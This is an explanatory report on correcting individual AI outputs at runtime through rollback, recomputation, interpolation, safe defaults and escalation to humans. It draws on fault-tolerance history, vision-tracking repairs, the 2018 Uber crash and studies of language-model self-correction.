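# Correcting AI Outputs at Runtime: Rollback, Recomputation, Interpolation, Safe Defaults and Escalation to Humans

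## What runtime correction is and how a response is chosen

Runtime correction means changing, replacing or undoing a single output of an artificial-intelligence (AI) system while the system is in use. The output may be a chatbot's answer, a steering command, an X-ray reading, or a payment sent by a software agent. When an output looks wrong, software or a person steps in before it does harm, or soon afterwards. The correction does not change the model that produced the output.

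In retraining, by contrast, engineers change the model so that it will make fewer such mistakes in future. Computer scientists in the 1970s called a wrong item of information an error, and the defect behind it a fault. *Development of Software Fault-Tolerance Techniques* (Melliar-Smith, 1983) gives the example of a database, where someone repairs the error by changing the bad records and the fault by replacing the failing program. Most systems need usable records before they can continue, but many can continue with the defective program still in place. Runtime correction repairs errors. Retraining may help next month's customers, but it doesn't correct the wrong refund a customer received this morning.

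Testing before release checks outputs that nobody depends on yet, and it cannot catch every problem because conditions change once a system goes live. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) lists some of these changes: incoming data shifts, other software that the system relies on breaks, and relationships that the model learned stop holding. A system can keep answering promptly and in the right format while its answers get worse. The paper's review of 94 academic and practitioner sources also shows that the evidence for monitoring methods is thin. Of the 78 sources that present a monitoring approach or tool, 45 contain no formal evaluation, 24 report offline or controlled tests, and only nine report an evaluation in live production. According to the review, software already does much of the watching and alerting, while people still do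 much of the investigating and responding.

### From alarm to response

A correction has four steps. A monitor watches the system's inputs, outputs or internal signals. It raises an alarm when something looks wrong. The system then selects a response, and something checks whether the response worked.

*An Explainable Agentic AI Framework for Distribution System Load Restoration* (2026) gives a small example from electricity supply, in which language models propose and select plans for restoring power in a local network. Ordinary software checks each reply and raises an alarm if the reply is missing, breaks the required format, or names an action outside a list of permitted ones. After an alarm, the program scores every candidate plan with a fixed formula, without using a language model, and takes the plan with the highest score. The formula adds the load and the number of critical customers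 that the plan would reconnect, then subtracts penalties for overloaded lines and voltages outside their limits. The monitor is crude, because a well-formed reply that picks the worse of two permitted plans raises no alarm.

The possible responses depend on when the monitor checks an action. *SARC* (2026), a design for governing software agents, has checks before, during and after each action. A check beforehand can block the action, and one that runs alongside can interrupt it, for instance when costs build up. A check afterwards can only prevent the next action.

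The last step is easy to skip. Wang, Pei and colleagues (2026) point out in *Agent System Operations* that an agent can finish a task without succeeding at it. A coding agent, for example, can finish building a program that is still full of bugs. A repair can likewise finish without fixing the problem. The paper's sequence for maintaining agents also includes a stage for finding the root cause, between detection and resolution. Runtime correction often omits this stage because a system with half a second to act has no time to find out why it went wrong.

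Some writers treat the response as part of the monitor. *Formal Methods Meet LLMs* (2026) defines an "intervening monitor" as a program that may rewrite the next input or the proposed output to keep a stated rule satisfied. For example, it can take the next output from a safer model when the predicted probability of a violation is high. Separating the monitor from the response is more useful in this report, because the same alarm can trigger different responses with very different results.

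### The five responses

Rollback returns a system to a checkpoint, which is a state it saved before the faulty action. A writer who ruins a document and reopens yesterday's copy has performed a rollback. Restoring a checkpoint cannot undo some effects. The only option then is compensation, a new action that offsets the old one, as a refund offsets a payment.

Recomputation generates the output again, using the same model, a changed prompt or another model. A shopkeeper who doubts a total and adds up the column again is recomputing.

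Interpolation replaces a missing or implausible value with an estimate based on neighbouring values. If a weather station recorded 14 degrees at two o'clock, nothing at three and 16 at four, 15 is a reasonable estimate for three o'clock.

A safe default is a fixed, conservative output or action that the system substitutes for one flagged as unreliable. For example, some traffic lights flash red in every direction after their controller fails.

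Escalation passes the decision to a human. For example, a self-service till calls an attendant when the weight in the bagging area is wrong.

Another option is to let the output pass despite the alarm, which is often right. The word "fallback" covers any substitute source of output, whether a simpler program, a less capable model or a person. Microsoft uses the term this broadly in a design pattern where the system hands over to an older technology, a simpler version of the model or a human once its uncertainty passes a set threshold.

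Other papers classify the responses differently. Tallam (2026), in *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents*, lists six ways to interrupt a software agent: pause, escalate, narrow the agent's permissions, modify the action, defer it, and roll it back. Bhadane, Yerramsetti and colleagues (2026), in *Runtime Control for AI Agents*, separate rollback from the other responses because, they argue, undoing an effect is not a stronger form of refusing an action. That seems right, since a refusal comes before any harm and causes at most a delay, while a rollback begins after harm that may already have spread.

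### The recovery block

Engineers combined several of these responses half a century ago. Horning, Lauer and colleagues (1974), in *A Program Structure for Error Detection and Recovery*, proposed what became the recovery block, a way of structuring a program so that it automatically preserves the information it needs for a restart. Randell (1978), in *System Structure for Software Fault Tolerance*, describes the aim as coping with leftover design errors, particularly in system software, and not merely with occasional hardware malfunctions. An identical spare can replace a worn-out part, but a second copy of a wrongly designed program will repeat the mistake, so the spare has to be a different program.

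Melliar-Smith, one of the four inventors, later set out the procedure in full for NASA:

1. The program saves its state. In practice it keeps the old value of each outside variable just before overwriting it for the first time.
2. It runs the primary version of the code.
3. It applies an acceptance test, a true-or-false check on the result.
4. If the result passes, the program moves on and ignores the alternates.
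5. If the result fails, or the primary version crashes or exceeds its time limit, the program restores the saved state, runs an alternate version and applies the same test.
6. If no version passes, the whole block has failed. Any block that encloses it then restores its own, earlier state and tries its own alternate.

Step 5 is a rollback followed by a recomputation. It does not involve diagnosing the fault, because the rollback erases everything the faulty version did.

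Melliar-Smith illustrates the test with a program that sorts a list of numbers. The test requires that the output be in order and that its sum equal the sum of the input. It doesn't check that the output holds exactly the same numbers, because that would take more work. It would therefore wrongly accept 2, 4, 6 as the sorted form of 6, 1, 5, since the output is in order and both sums are 12. In another of his examples, the program must add an item to a list. The later alternates drop the item, then the old list, and finally return an empty list with a warning, which is a safe default, though he doesn't call it one.

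His analysis of the odds still holds. In a single block with nothing nested inside, if a version produces a wrong result with probability f and the test misses it with probability g, the chance that a wrong result gets through is about f × g. With invented figures of one in a thousand for f and one in ten for g, that is one in ten thousand. Improving the test lowers this number much more than adding a third or fourth alternate, which barely changes it because alternates help only after the test has caught an error.

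The calculation assumes that the versions and the test fail independently, an assumption Melliar-Smith himself distrusted. A misunderstanding in the design can cause faults in every version and in the test. Engineers have already removed most simple mistakes from flight-control software, so he expected a high proportion of the remaining faults to be shared. He concluded that recovery blocks alone would not make such software reliable enough.

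The same worry applies to giving a language model a second try at the same task. *Same Winners, Different Success Rates* (2026) reports a small control with 16 cases in which the experimenters had not planted the agent's errors. Blind retrying succeeded in none of them, always replacing in 3, and always verifying in all 16. The verification used the evaluator's answer key, which no deployed system has, so its score is an upper bound. The result for blind retrying is more informative, although with so few cases its true success rate could still be as high as 21%.

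Restoring saved variables also doesn't undo effects outside the computer. In the teaching notes *Software Design Techniques*, Johnson warns that a recovery block becomes complicated if the failed module has had side effects on the equipment it controls. Software agents face a version of this problem when a call to an outside tool times out. Retrying may duplicate an effect that had already gone through, but not retrying may leave the task unfinished (Liu, Liu and Lu, 2026, *RetryBench*).

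### Thresholds, missed errors and false alarms

Many monitors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold, which someone has to choose. A missed error is a wrong output that raises no alarm, and a false alarm is an alarm on an acceptable output. For a given monitor, moving the threshold to reduce one usually increases the other.

Even a decent monitor can raise mostly false alarms, because good outputs are so much more common than bad ones. Suppose a system produces 1,000 outputs, of which 20 are wrong. With a low threshold, the monitor catches 18 of the 20 but also flags 49 of the 980 good ones, so only 18 of its 67 alarms (27%) are correct. With a high threshold, it catches only 12 wrong outputs but flags just 5 good ones, so 12 of its 17 alarms (71%) are correct.

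Melliar-Smith noted that engineers can find unnecessary rejections by checking a log of failed acceptance tests, while a wrong result that passed is harder to locate. People who tune a threshold from the log will therefore learn much more about false alarms than about missed errors.

Bhadane and colleagues tested a controller that rechecks an earlier approval whenever the relevant facts change. In one example, an agent approves a $4,800 insurance payout under a rule that sends payouts of $5,000 or more to a senior reviewer. Before the money is sent, a new estimate raises the loss to $7,200, so the controller holds the payment and requests the review. They replayed 42 scripted cases with this controller and with one that never rechecked. Of the 23 actions that should not have gone ahead, 15 took effect without rechecking and 1 took effect with it. Referrals to a human rose from 5 to 14 out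 of 43 proposed actions, and the rechecking controller needlessly held one of the 15 harmless cases. The replay shows that rechecking can prevent wrong actions while increasing referrals and needless holds, but it gives very little evidence of how large these effects would be in real use because, as Bhadane and colleagues acknowledge, they wrote the cases themselves and deliberately chose a comparison controller that could not recheck.

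### The expected-cost rule

A simple way to choose a response is to estimate the average loss from each and take the one with the lowest. Let p be the chance that a flagged output is wrong. The average loss from a response is the loss it causes whether or not the output is wrong, plus p times the harm that would remain if the output was wrong.

In an invented example, a wrong output that gets through causes a loss of 100, and p is the probability that the flagged output is wrong. Letting the output pass has an expected loss of 100p. Recomputing adds a loss of 1 for the extra run, and half of the errors recur, so its expected loss is 1 + 50p. Escalating to a human adds a loss of 5, and the human misses one error in ten, so the expected loss is 5 + 10p. The safe default has a loss of 10 whether or not the flagged output is wrong, because it replaces a possibly good output with a mediocre one.

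| Response | Expected cost | p = 0.01 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.30 | p = 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Let it pass | 100p | 1 | 5 | 30 | 70 |
| Recompute | 1 + 50p | 1.5 | 3.5 | 16 | 36 |
| Ask a human | 5 + 10p | 5.1 | 5.5 | 8 | 12 |
| Safe default | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |

Passing the output through is cheapest when p is below 0.02. Recomputing is cheapest from 0.02 to 0.10, escalating to a human from 0.10 to 0.50, and using the safe default above 0.50. The most suspect outputs never reach a person because paying someone to confirm that an output is wrong is poor value when it probably is and an acceptable substitute is available.

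The rule can also determine the threshold. The low setting above gave p = 0.27, so its 67 alarms should go to a human, at a cost of 515. Its two missed errors add 200, for a total of 715. The high setting gave p = 0.71, so its alarms should trigger the safe default. Its 17 alarms cost 170 and its eight missed errors cost 800, for a total of 970. With these costs, the low setting is better even though it produces ten times as many false alarms. Changing the threshold also changed which response was best, so it makes little sense to tune the monitor before choosing the response. In *RESCUE* (2026), a study of runtime monitors for robots, the procedure selected thresholds that produced no alarms on held-out data for five of eight pairings of a monitor with a response, in effect letting everything pass.

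If waiting for the human adds 5 to the cost of escalation and the reviewer's accuracy stays the same, escalation costs 10 + 10p. That is more than the safe default's 10 for any p above zero, and at p = 0 letting the output pass costs nothing, so escalation never has the lowest cost. Recomputing now has the lowest cost for p from 0.02 to 0.18, and the safe default does above that. Any waiting cost above 3.2 would rule out escalation.

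In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove a version of the rule for an agent that either acts on its own prediction or asks a human, whose answer is correct by definition. If p is the probability that the prediction is wrong, acting costs p times the cost of an error on average, and asking costs the human's labour. Asking therefore costs less when p is greater than the labour cost divided by the error cost. If an error costs four times as much as the labour, the agent should ask whenever its chance of being right is below 75%.

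### What the rule leaves out

The weak point is p, which has to be estimated. In the invented example, a system that estimates p at 0.08 when it is really 0.30 will recompute, at an expected cost of 16, although escalating to a human would have cost 8. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove that a constant bias in the estimate raises the expected cost, and that a larger bias raises it further. They then tested eight language models on predictions about hotel bookings, loan applications, toxic comments and film preferences. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it escalated, and it exceeded the model's actual accuracy in 201 of 304 combinations of model and condition.

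They tested several remedies on a small model, Qwen3.5-9B. Telling it that the penalty for a wrong answer was four times the penalty for escalating raised its share of correct decisions only from 62.0% to 63.9%. Adding extended reasoning raised the share to 78.8%. Further training on worked examples of the penalty calculation brought it to essentially 100%, including on a dataset not used in the training. But the prompts in that test included a figure for the prediction's accuracy. Without it, the share fell to about 84% because the model made up a figure. A model can easily be taught the calculation, but it still needs a trustworthy p, which is harder to obtain.

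Some designs avoid estimating p and instead try responses in a fixed order. *From Agent Loops to Structured Graphs* (2026) proposes that agents retry the failed step, then patch it, then ask for a new plan, without skipping any of these. This approach suits cases where the first response takes few resources and does no damage. The system still has to establish whether each response worked, which can be just as hard as estimating p. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) works out when it is worth trying a task at low effort and retrying failures at high effort, assuming a reliable outside verdict on whether the first attempt was correct. Here too, as with Melliar-Smith's g, a retry is of little use without a good test.

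The rule also doesn't account for time. A penalty for waiting treats delay as a matter of degree, but a car approaching an obstacle has a deadline, and a response that arrives after it is useless. Microsoft's list of common pitfalls includes fallbacks that come too late to help, hand-over signals that people fail to notice, and people who take over without knowing what to do next. Where many systems share a few human helpers, each new alarm also lengthens the queue for the rest, so the penalty for escalating to a human isn't fixed.

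Finally, the rule assigns the same loss to every wrong output, whether or not anyone can reverse its effects. If staff could spot and undo every error, reducing the loss from 100 to 8, passing the output would have the lowest expected loss up to p = 0.25, and recomputing would have the lowest above that. Escalating to a human or using the safe default would never be the best choice. If the effect is permanent, 100 may be far too low, and the average doesn't show how bad the worst case is.

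## Filling gaps in what a vision system sees

Interpolation needs neighbouring values, and video supplies plenty of them. A camera on a car or above a street records many images, or frames, every second, and an object detector draws a box around each car or person it finds in each frame. Many detectors process every frame separately, so a car that stays in plain view can have a box in one frame, none in the next and a box again in the one after. Engineers call this flicker. Because real cars don't vanish and reappear between frames, a program can spot the gap without any information about how the detector works, and it can use the frames on either side to estimate the missing box.

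### Model assertions

Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020), in *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, turned this idea into a general method. A model assertion is a short function, written by a developer, that scores a model's recent inputs and outputs, with zero meaning that nothing looks wrong.

To detect flicker, the developer supplies a function that matches boxes belonging to the same object, and a time T. The assertion raises an alarm if an object appears and then vanishes, or vanishes and then reappears, within T seconds. The right T depends on the task. Kang and colleagues suggest one second for television footage that cuts often, and 30 seconds for a program that distinguishes walking from cycling. The developer can also list attributes that should stay constant for each object, such as whether it is a car or a lorry.

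The software then proposes a repair. If an object's label changes, the default is to use its most common label. If an object flickers, the software proposes to add, remove or change a detection. To add one, the developer has to supply extra code that works out where the box should go, for instance by averaging the object's positions in nearby frames.

Kang and colleagues tested assertions on night-time street video, driving data from cameras and lidar (laser ranging), heart recordings, and 50 hours of television news. They didn't use the flicker rule on the driving data, which had only two frames a second. To measure precision, they drew 50 alarms at random for each of six assertions and checked them by hand. Depending on the assertion, 88% to 100% of the alarms were real model errors. Precision was 96% for the flicker rule and 88% for a related rule that flags objects that appear too briefly.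 In the remaining cases, the detector was right and the matching function had lost track of the object, so a repair would have changed correct output.

These percentages measure how accurate the alarms were, not how many errors the assertions missed or whether the proposed boxes were in the right places. But the method caught errors that the detector had made with high confidence, which a monitor based on the detector's uncertainty would have missed.

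The largest measured gain came from retraining. Kang and colleagues trained the detector on 1,000 frames of the street video, 750 of which had triggered the flicker rule, using the automatic corrections and no human labels. Its mean average precision, a score out of 100 that rises with correct detections and falls with false ones, rose from 34.4 to 49.9. On the driving data, where lidar detections supplied the missing camera boxes, the score rose from 10.6 to 14.1. Accuracy on the heart recordings rose only from 70.7% to 72.1%.

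### Why live correction is harder

The gains came from retraining the models, and no vehicle in the experiments used a corrected box to steer. Kang and colleagues acknowledge that they had not thoroughly evaluated assertions in real-time systems, where the checks might take too long. A bad box could also do more harm in a live system, where it may go straight to the braking system, than in training, where it is one label among a thousand.

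A deeper problem is that interpolation has to wait for a later detection. Suppose a tracker, the software that follows objects from frame to frame, records an object at position 90 and then at 100. The detector misses it in the third frame and finds it at 104 in the fourth. Once the fourth frame arrives, interpolation puts the missing position at 102, halfway between 100 and 104. A system that needs an answer during the third frame has to extrapolate. The object moved 10 units between the first two frames, so at constant speed it would now be at 110. But it was slowing down, and had reached only 104 by the fourth frame. Interpolation is more accurate here because it uses the fourth frame, which wasn't available when the answer was due.

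The alarm also comes late, because the flicker rule fires only when an object that vanished has reappeared. During the third frame, the rule cannot distinguish a car that the detector has missed from one that has turned off the road.

*Albireo* (Taherin, Cano and colleagues, 2026) repairs missed detections using only past frames. Its software keeps a Kalman filter for each object, a running estimate of the object's position, size and motion, along with a measure of how uncertain that estimate is. The uncertainty grows with every prediction and shrinks with every new detection. When the detector misses an established object whose last detection had high confidence, the software outputs the predicted box, for at most two missed frames in a row.

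On 200 dashcam clips, versions without this simple repair scored between 0.572 and 0.578 for average precision on a scale from 0 to 1, and the full system scored 0.617. Most of this gain made up for accuracy that the rest of the design had lost. Albireo saves energy by running the detector on only some frames, and the full system beat ordinary frame-by-frame detection by just 0.8 percentage points. Taherin and colleagues make no guarantee for safety-critical use.

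The limit of two frames makes sense, because the error of a constant-speed guess grows with the square of the time. If a car ahead brakes at 7 metres per second squared and the camera takes ten frames a second, the guess is 0.14 metres out after two frames and 2.8 metres out after nine. Some designs do keep guessing for nine frames. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario with a stopped car ahead, in which the tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses and another five misses lead to a crash. Smoothing keeps the car tracked for those nine frames, but the rest of the system may have no sign during that time that the detector is missing it.

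A monitor could instead look for signs of error inside the detector, without waiting for the object to return. *TRIM* (2026) does this for three-dimensional detection, using statistics from several frames. Its strongest version flagged 64% of correct cases when set to catch 90% of errors, and 76% when set to catch 95%. If 20 outputs in 1,000 were wrong, the 90% setting would give 18 correct alarms and about 629 false ones. Using eight frames instead of one helped only a little at the 95% setting.

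### Invented objects and hidden ones

Carrying a box through a gap can make the system report an object that isn't there. If a car turns off the road while hidden behind a lorry, a tracker that bridges gaps keeps reporting it for a few frames in a place that is now empty. Interpolation can also reinforce a mistake. If a detector reports a reflection in a shop window in two frames but not in the one between them, the flicker rule fills in the middle frame, and the false object then appears in three frames instead of two. A car that acts on the result may brake hard for no reason while traffic is close behind.

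Smoothing can also hide a real object. To remove stray detections, a program can delete anything that appears too briefly, or wait for several detections before it reports a new object, as Albireo does. But a child who steps out from behind a parked van also has no earlier detections. At ten frames a second, a car doing 45 mph travels about 4 metres between the first and third detections. Voting on labels has a similar weakness, since several wrong "vehicle" labels outvote one correct "pedestrian" label.

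A tracker that is slow to drop objects produces more phantoms, and one that is slow to accept them misses more real people. For objects directly ahead, it seems sensible to accept them quickly and drop them slowly, although the car will then brake for more phantoms.

### Looking again, or assuming the worst

None of this helps with an object the detector has never found, because there is no earlier box to carry forward. After a quick first pass, *Check Your Blind Spots* (2026) places hypothetical objects around the car, tests where one would change the driving plan, and runs the detector again on those parts of the image. This is a form of recomputation, and the objects it adds come from the image rather than from a guess about motion. On three driving datasets, it found 41.5%, 51.1% and 75.5% of the missed objects that would each have required braking on their own. That was two to five times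 as many as methods that only recheck objects already detected.

Another approach is to keep the doubtful estimate and act on the most dangerous situation that could have produced it. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, trained a second network on recorded data to work out which true situations are consistent with a given reading. Suppose the camera software reports a gap of 30 metres to the car in front, and such readings have come from real gaps of anywhere between 20 and 35 metres. The controller then acts as though the gap were 20. (These distances are invented.)

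Miao and colleagues tested the method on simulated cruise control in different weather conditions. Of 45 scenarios in which the uncorrected system had become unsafe, the correction kept 33 safe, and the corrected runs took only 2.8% longer on average. The researchers suggest that the other 12 failed because the learned range of situations was wrong. For example, if the real gap is 15 metres but the smallest gap in the range is 20, acting on the worst case in the range is still too optimistic.

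### Clamping values inside the network

A related repair works on the numbers inside a neural network. A stray particle occasionally flips a bit in a computer chip, changing a stored 0 to a 1 or the reverse. The number hardly changes if the bit is low-order, but flipping a high-order bit can turn 2 into 1,026. Later layers may spread and amplify the error until the output is wrong, and the program gives no sign of a fault.

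*A Low-cost Fault Corrector for Deep Neural Networks through Range Restriction* (Chen, Li and Pattabiraman, 2020) presents Ranger, a tool that limits the damage. Before deployment, Ranger runs the network on a fifth of the training data and records the range of values in selected layers. In use, it clamps any value outside that range to the nearest limit. If the recorded maximum is 10, the faulty 1,026 becomes 10. The correct value was 2, but networks tolerate small errors well. In one test, a fault changed a steering angle from 156.58 degrees to −46.47, and with Ranger the result was 156.91.

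Chen and colleagues injected thousands of random bit flips into eight networks. Clamping reduced the share of faults that corrupted the output from 14.92% to 0.44% in six image classifiers. The share fell from 24.98% to 0.49% in one steering model, but only from 20.42% to 7.35% in another, whose last step magnified small errors. Clamping did not change accuracy when there was no fault, and it added about 0.5% to the computation. Running the network a second time to recover the right answer would take far longer, which matters in a car that has about 33 milliseconds for each frame.

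A tighter limit catches more faults but also changes more correct values. Chen and colleagues retrained the weaker steering model and then lowered its limits from the largest value seen to the 99.9th percentile. The share of faults that threw the steering off by more than 120 degrees fell from 2.23% to 0.27%, while the average steering error without any fault rose from 2.65 to 2.88 degrees. They also tried resetting out-of-range values to zero in one classifier, and three of five outputs came out wrong because zero was too far from the values the network needed. *Towards a Safety Case for Hardware Fault Tolerance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) also considers rescaling the oversized values, since clamping loses the differences between them.

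Clamping can only repair values that are out of range. *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (2026) found that clamping with Ranger gave no protection against deliberate attacks on networks that compute with 8-bit integers, where the number format already keeps wrong values within the permitted range. Estimating a replacement has limits too. In *BARE-AI* (2026), transformers recovered poorly when damaged weights (the network's stored parameters) were replaced with an average, because the remaining errors built up from layer to layer.

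### The 2018 Uber crash

A vision system cannot fill a gap from neighbouring values if its software has discarded them. On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving unit struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself at about 45 mph with one human operator on board. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the software's decisions and set them out second by second in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

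The sensors detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the system tracked her until the crash, but its label for her kept changing. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded its record of the object's past movement. It assumed that objects labelled "other" were standing still, and that vehicles and bicycles in a lane would generally travel along it.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
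|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Standing still |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Standing still |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the left of the car |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Alternates between vehicle and other | Alternates between standing still and the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Standing still |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Standing still, partly in the car's way |
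| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane and in its way |

A consistency assertion on the labels could have raised an alarm while they were alternating, from 3.8 to 2.7 seconds before impact. The NTSB's braking tests imply that full braking as late as 2.0 seconds before impact would have stopped the car short of the pedestrian. But the alarm would have depended on how the assertion matched detections to objects. Kang and colleagues give a box the same identity for as long as it persists in the video and treat its label as a separate attribute, but Uber's software treated a relabelled object as a new one. An assertion that relied on Uber's identities would have found a series of short-lived objects, each with a consistent label.

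The default repair, using the most common label so far, would also have failed, because that label was either "vehicle" or "other" and both were wrong. With a steady "vehicle" label, the system would have kept predicting that she was travelling up the next lane. The useful repair was to keep her past positions when the label changed, because together they showed something crossing the road towards the car.

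When the software recognised an emergency 1.2 seconds before impact, a built-in delay held off braking for one second while the system checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber's engineers had added the delay because they worried that false alarms would cause violent manoeuvres. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If it still could not avoid a crash within its braking limits after that second, it was designed to sound a warning and slow the car gradually, without using maximum braking just to soften the impact. The operator had spent most of the last six seconds looking down towards her phone. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the woman at 39 mph.

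When the delay began, the car was already too close to stop in time. At 43 mph, it needed about 27 metres to stop at its software's braking limit, and it had about 22. Slowing down could still have helped, by softening the impact or giving the woman time to get clear. The car's factory-fitted emergency braking might have slowed it, but Uber had switched that off during automated driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo, which made the car, later simulated its braking system's response to 20 variations of the woman's movement. Assuming the sensors worked ideally, the car avoided her in 17 of them and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three.

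The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to watch the road, and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and weak oversight of its operators among the contributing factors. It estimated that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to respond. It accepted that a brief delay might be technically reasonable in a system under development, where false alarms are expected. But Uber relied on the operator to make the correction without alerting her that one was needed.

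After the crash, Uber changed the software so that it kept an object's past positions when the label changed, accounted for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk, and no longer delayed braking. When Uber simulated the crash with a newer version, the software identified the woman as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact and braked in time. That version also classified her correctly, so the simulation can't show how much keeping her past positions helped. Uber reported that removing the delay had not increased false alarms, but by then it was testing at no more than 25 mph on a one-mile loop.

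## Running a language model again after a suspected error

The usual way to correct a wrong answer from a language model is to run the model again, because a text answer, unlike a video frame, has no neighbours to average. Language models choose each word partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a different answer on a second run. When a safety filter blocks a request, some companies use another model for the second run. Recomputation doesn't help if the second answer repeats the mistake, and it does harm if it replaces a right answer with a wrong one.

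### Three repairs triggered by a probe

*The Knowing-Saying Gap* (Goel, Bandyopadhyay and Shenk, 2026) compared three kinds of recomputation on arithmetic problems with two to four steps. A program generated 500 problems about percentages, rates, compound interest and similar topics, and the models answered them one step at a time. To imitate a mistake early in a long task, the researchers made copies of the problems in which an earlier answer was wrong, for example ten times too large or in the wrong unit.

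The monitor was a probe, a small classifier that reads the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Goel and colleagues trained probes for three ordinary models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, and for a fourth, Qwen3-4B, with and without extended reasoning. Given one problem with a planted error and one without, the probes gave the faulty problem the higher score more than 98% of the time. But they were no better than chance at predicting which planted errors would lead to a wrong final answer. A model can recover from a bad figure, perhaps by going back to the original question, and the probe's score is about the same whether or not it recovers. The score therefore gives almost no information about the chance that the output is wrong, which the expected-cost rule requires.

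After an alarm, the software applied one of three repairs, at most three times per problem. One added an instruction to recheck the work. Another had the model redo the previous step and replaced the old answer with the new one. The third had the model write four versions of the current step, with different amounts of randomness, and kept the one with the lowest error score from the probe.

The paper's most detailed results come from 65 problems given to Qwen2.5-3B, one of the smallest models. Added up over the five types of planted error, they are:

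| Repair | Wrong answers rescued | Right answers spoiled | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recheck prompt | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regenerate the earlier step | 21 | 16 | +7.7 points |
| Sample four versions and select | 4 | 1 | +4.6 points |

Goel and colleagues write in their abstract that the recheck prompt made correct answers wrong about as often as it fixed wrong ones, but in these results it did neither.

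Regeneration has the largest net gain, at five more correct answers, but it rescued 21 answers and spoiled 16 that would have been correct without a monitor. If the harm of a spoiled answer exceeds the benefit of a rescued one by even 20%, sampling becomes the better repair. On Llama-3.1-8B, sampling rescued four answers and spoiled none. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because a repair that was equally likely to help or harm would produce four rescues in four changes one time in 16.

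Sampling also increased the total computation about tenfold, partly because the probe raised an alarm on 96% to 100% of the problems with planted errors. Regeneration needs only one extra run per alarm, but its effect depended on the type of error. It raised accuracy by 37.5 points on the 16 problems where the planted answer had the wrong unit, and lowered it by 18.2 points on the 11 where the planted answer used the wrong percentage (for example, 30% instead of 70%). The researchers suggest choosing the repair to suit the error, but they don't have the classifier for error types that this would require.

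A repair can also stop the probe from raising an alarm without fixing the answer. After regeneration, the probe raised an alarm on only 32% to 39% of the faulty problems, but accuracy didn't improve to match. A system that used the probe to check its repairs would therefore greatly overestimate how many had worked. Sampling has a related weakness, because it picks the version that scores lowest on a probe that can't predict the final answer.

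All of these models were weak at the task. Even without planted errors, the ordinary models got only 23% to 31% of final answers right. Extended reasoning lowered Qwen3-4B's accuracy on problems with planted errors from 27.9% to 1.2%. Its responses to those problems averaged only about 90 tokens (words or pieces of words), which is very short for a reasoning model, so the test's settings may have caused the drop. The experiment shows that repairs can spoil answers, but it is a poor guide to how often they would do so in a stronger system.

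### Asking a model to correct itself

Researchers have argued since 2023 over whether asking a model to recheck its answer helps. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked models to review their own answers without outside information. GPT-4's accuracy on school maths problems fell from 95.5% to 91.5% after one review and 89.0% after two. GPT-3.5's accuracy on common-sense questions fell from 75.8% to 38.1% after one review.

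Earlier studies had reported gains, but some had used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. With that help, GPT-3.5's score rose to 89.7% on the same common-sense questions. Using an answer key prevents the model from changing right answers, but no key is available in real use. Other studies found gains because their first prompt was poor. When Huang and colleagues improved the original instruction for a constrained writing task, the model scored 81.8 without revision and 75.1 with it.

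Those models are now obsolete, but the effect of a second pass on accuracy is still calculated the same way. Zhang (2026), in *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?*, sets out the calculation for 29 newer models with public weights. Let A be the share of first answers that are right, R the share of wrong answers that the second pass corrects, and H the share of right answers that it makes wrong. Accuracy then changes by (1 − A)R − AH, so it rises only if A is below R / (R + H). The break-even column in this table lists that threshold.

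| Model and task | Right at first | Wrong answers repaired | Right answers spoiled | Break-even | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, school maths | 17.4% | 35.0% | 19.1% | 65% | +25.5 points |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, school maths | 79.5% | 48.1% | 4.2% | 92% | +6.5 points |
| Llama-3.1-70B, reading questions | 89.3% | 35.0% | 5.4% | 87% | −1.1 points |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus, school maths | 92.5% | 27.3% | 2.5% | 91% | −0.3 points |

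Llama-3.1-70B corrected wrong answers at more than six times the rate at which it changed right answers to wrong ones, but its accuracy still fell because it started with many more right answers than wrong ones. Llama-3.1-8B's large gain looks less impressive given its initial score of 17.4%, since a better first prompt might have improved accuracy as much.

Across the study, revising every answer lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on yes-or-no reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Of the two reasoning models in the table, DeepSeek-R1-Distill and Phi-4-reasoning-plus, one gained accuracy and the other lost slightly. The Phi result is hard to interpret because about half of its first attempts hit a length limit before the reasoning finished.

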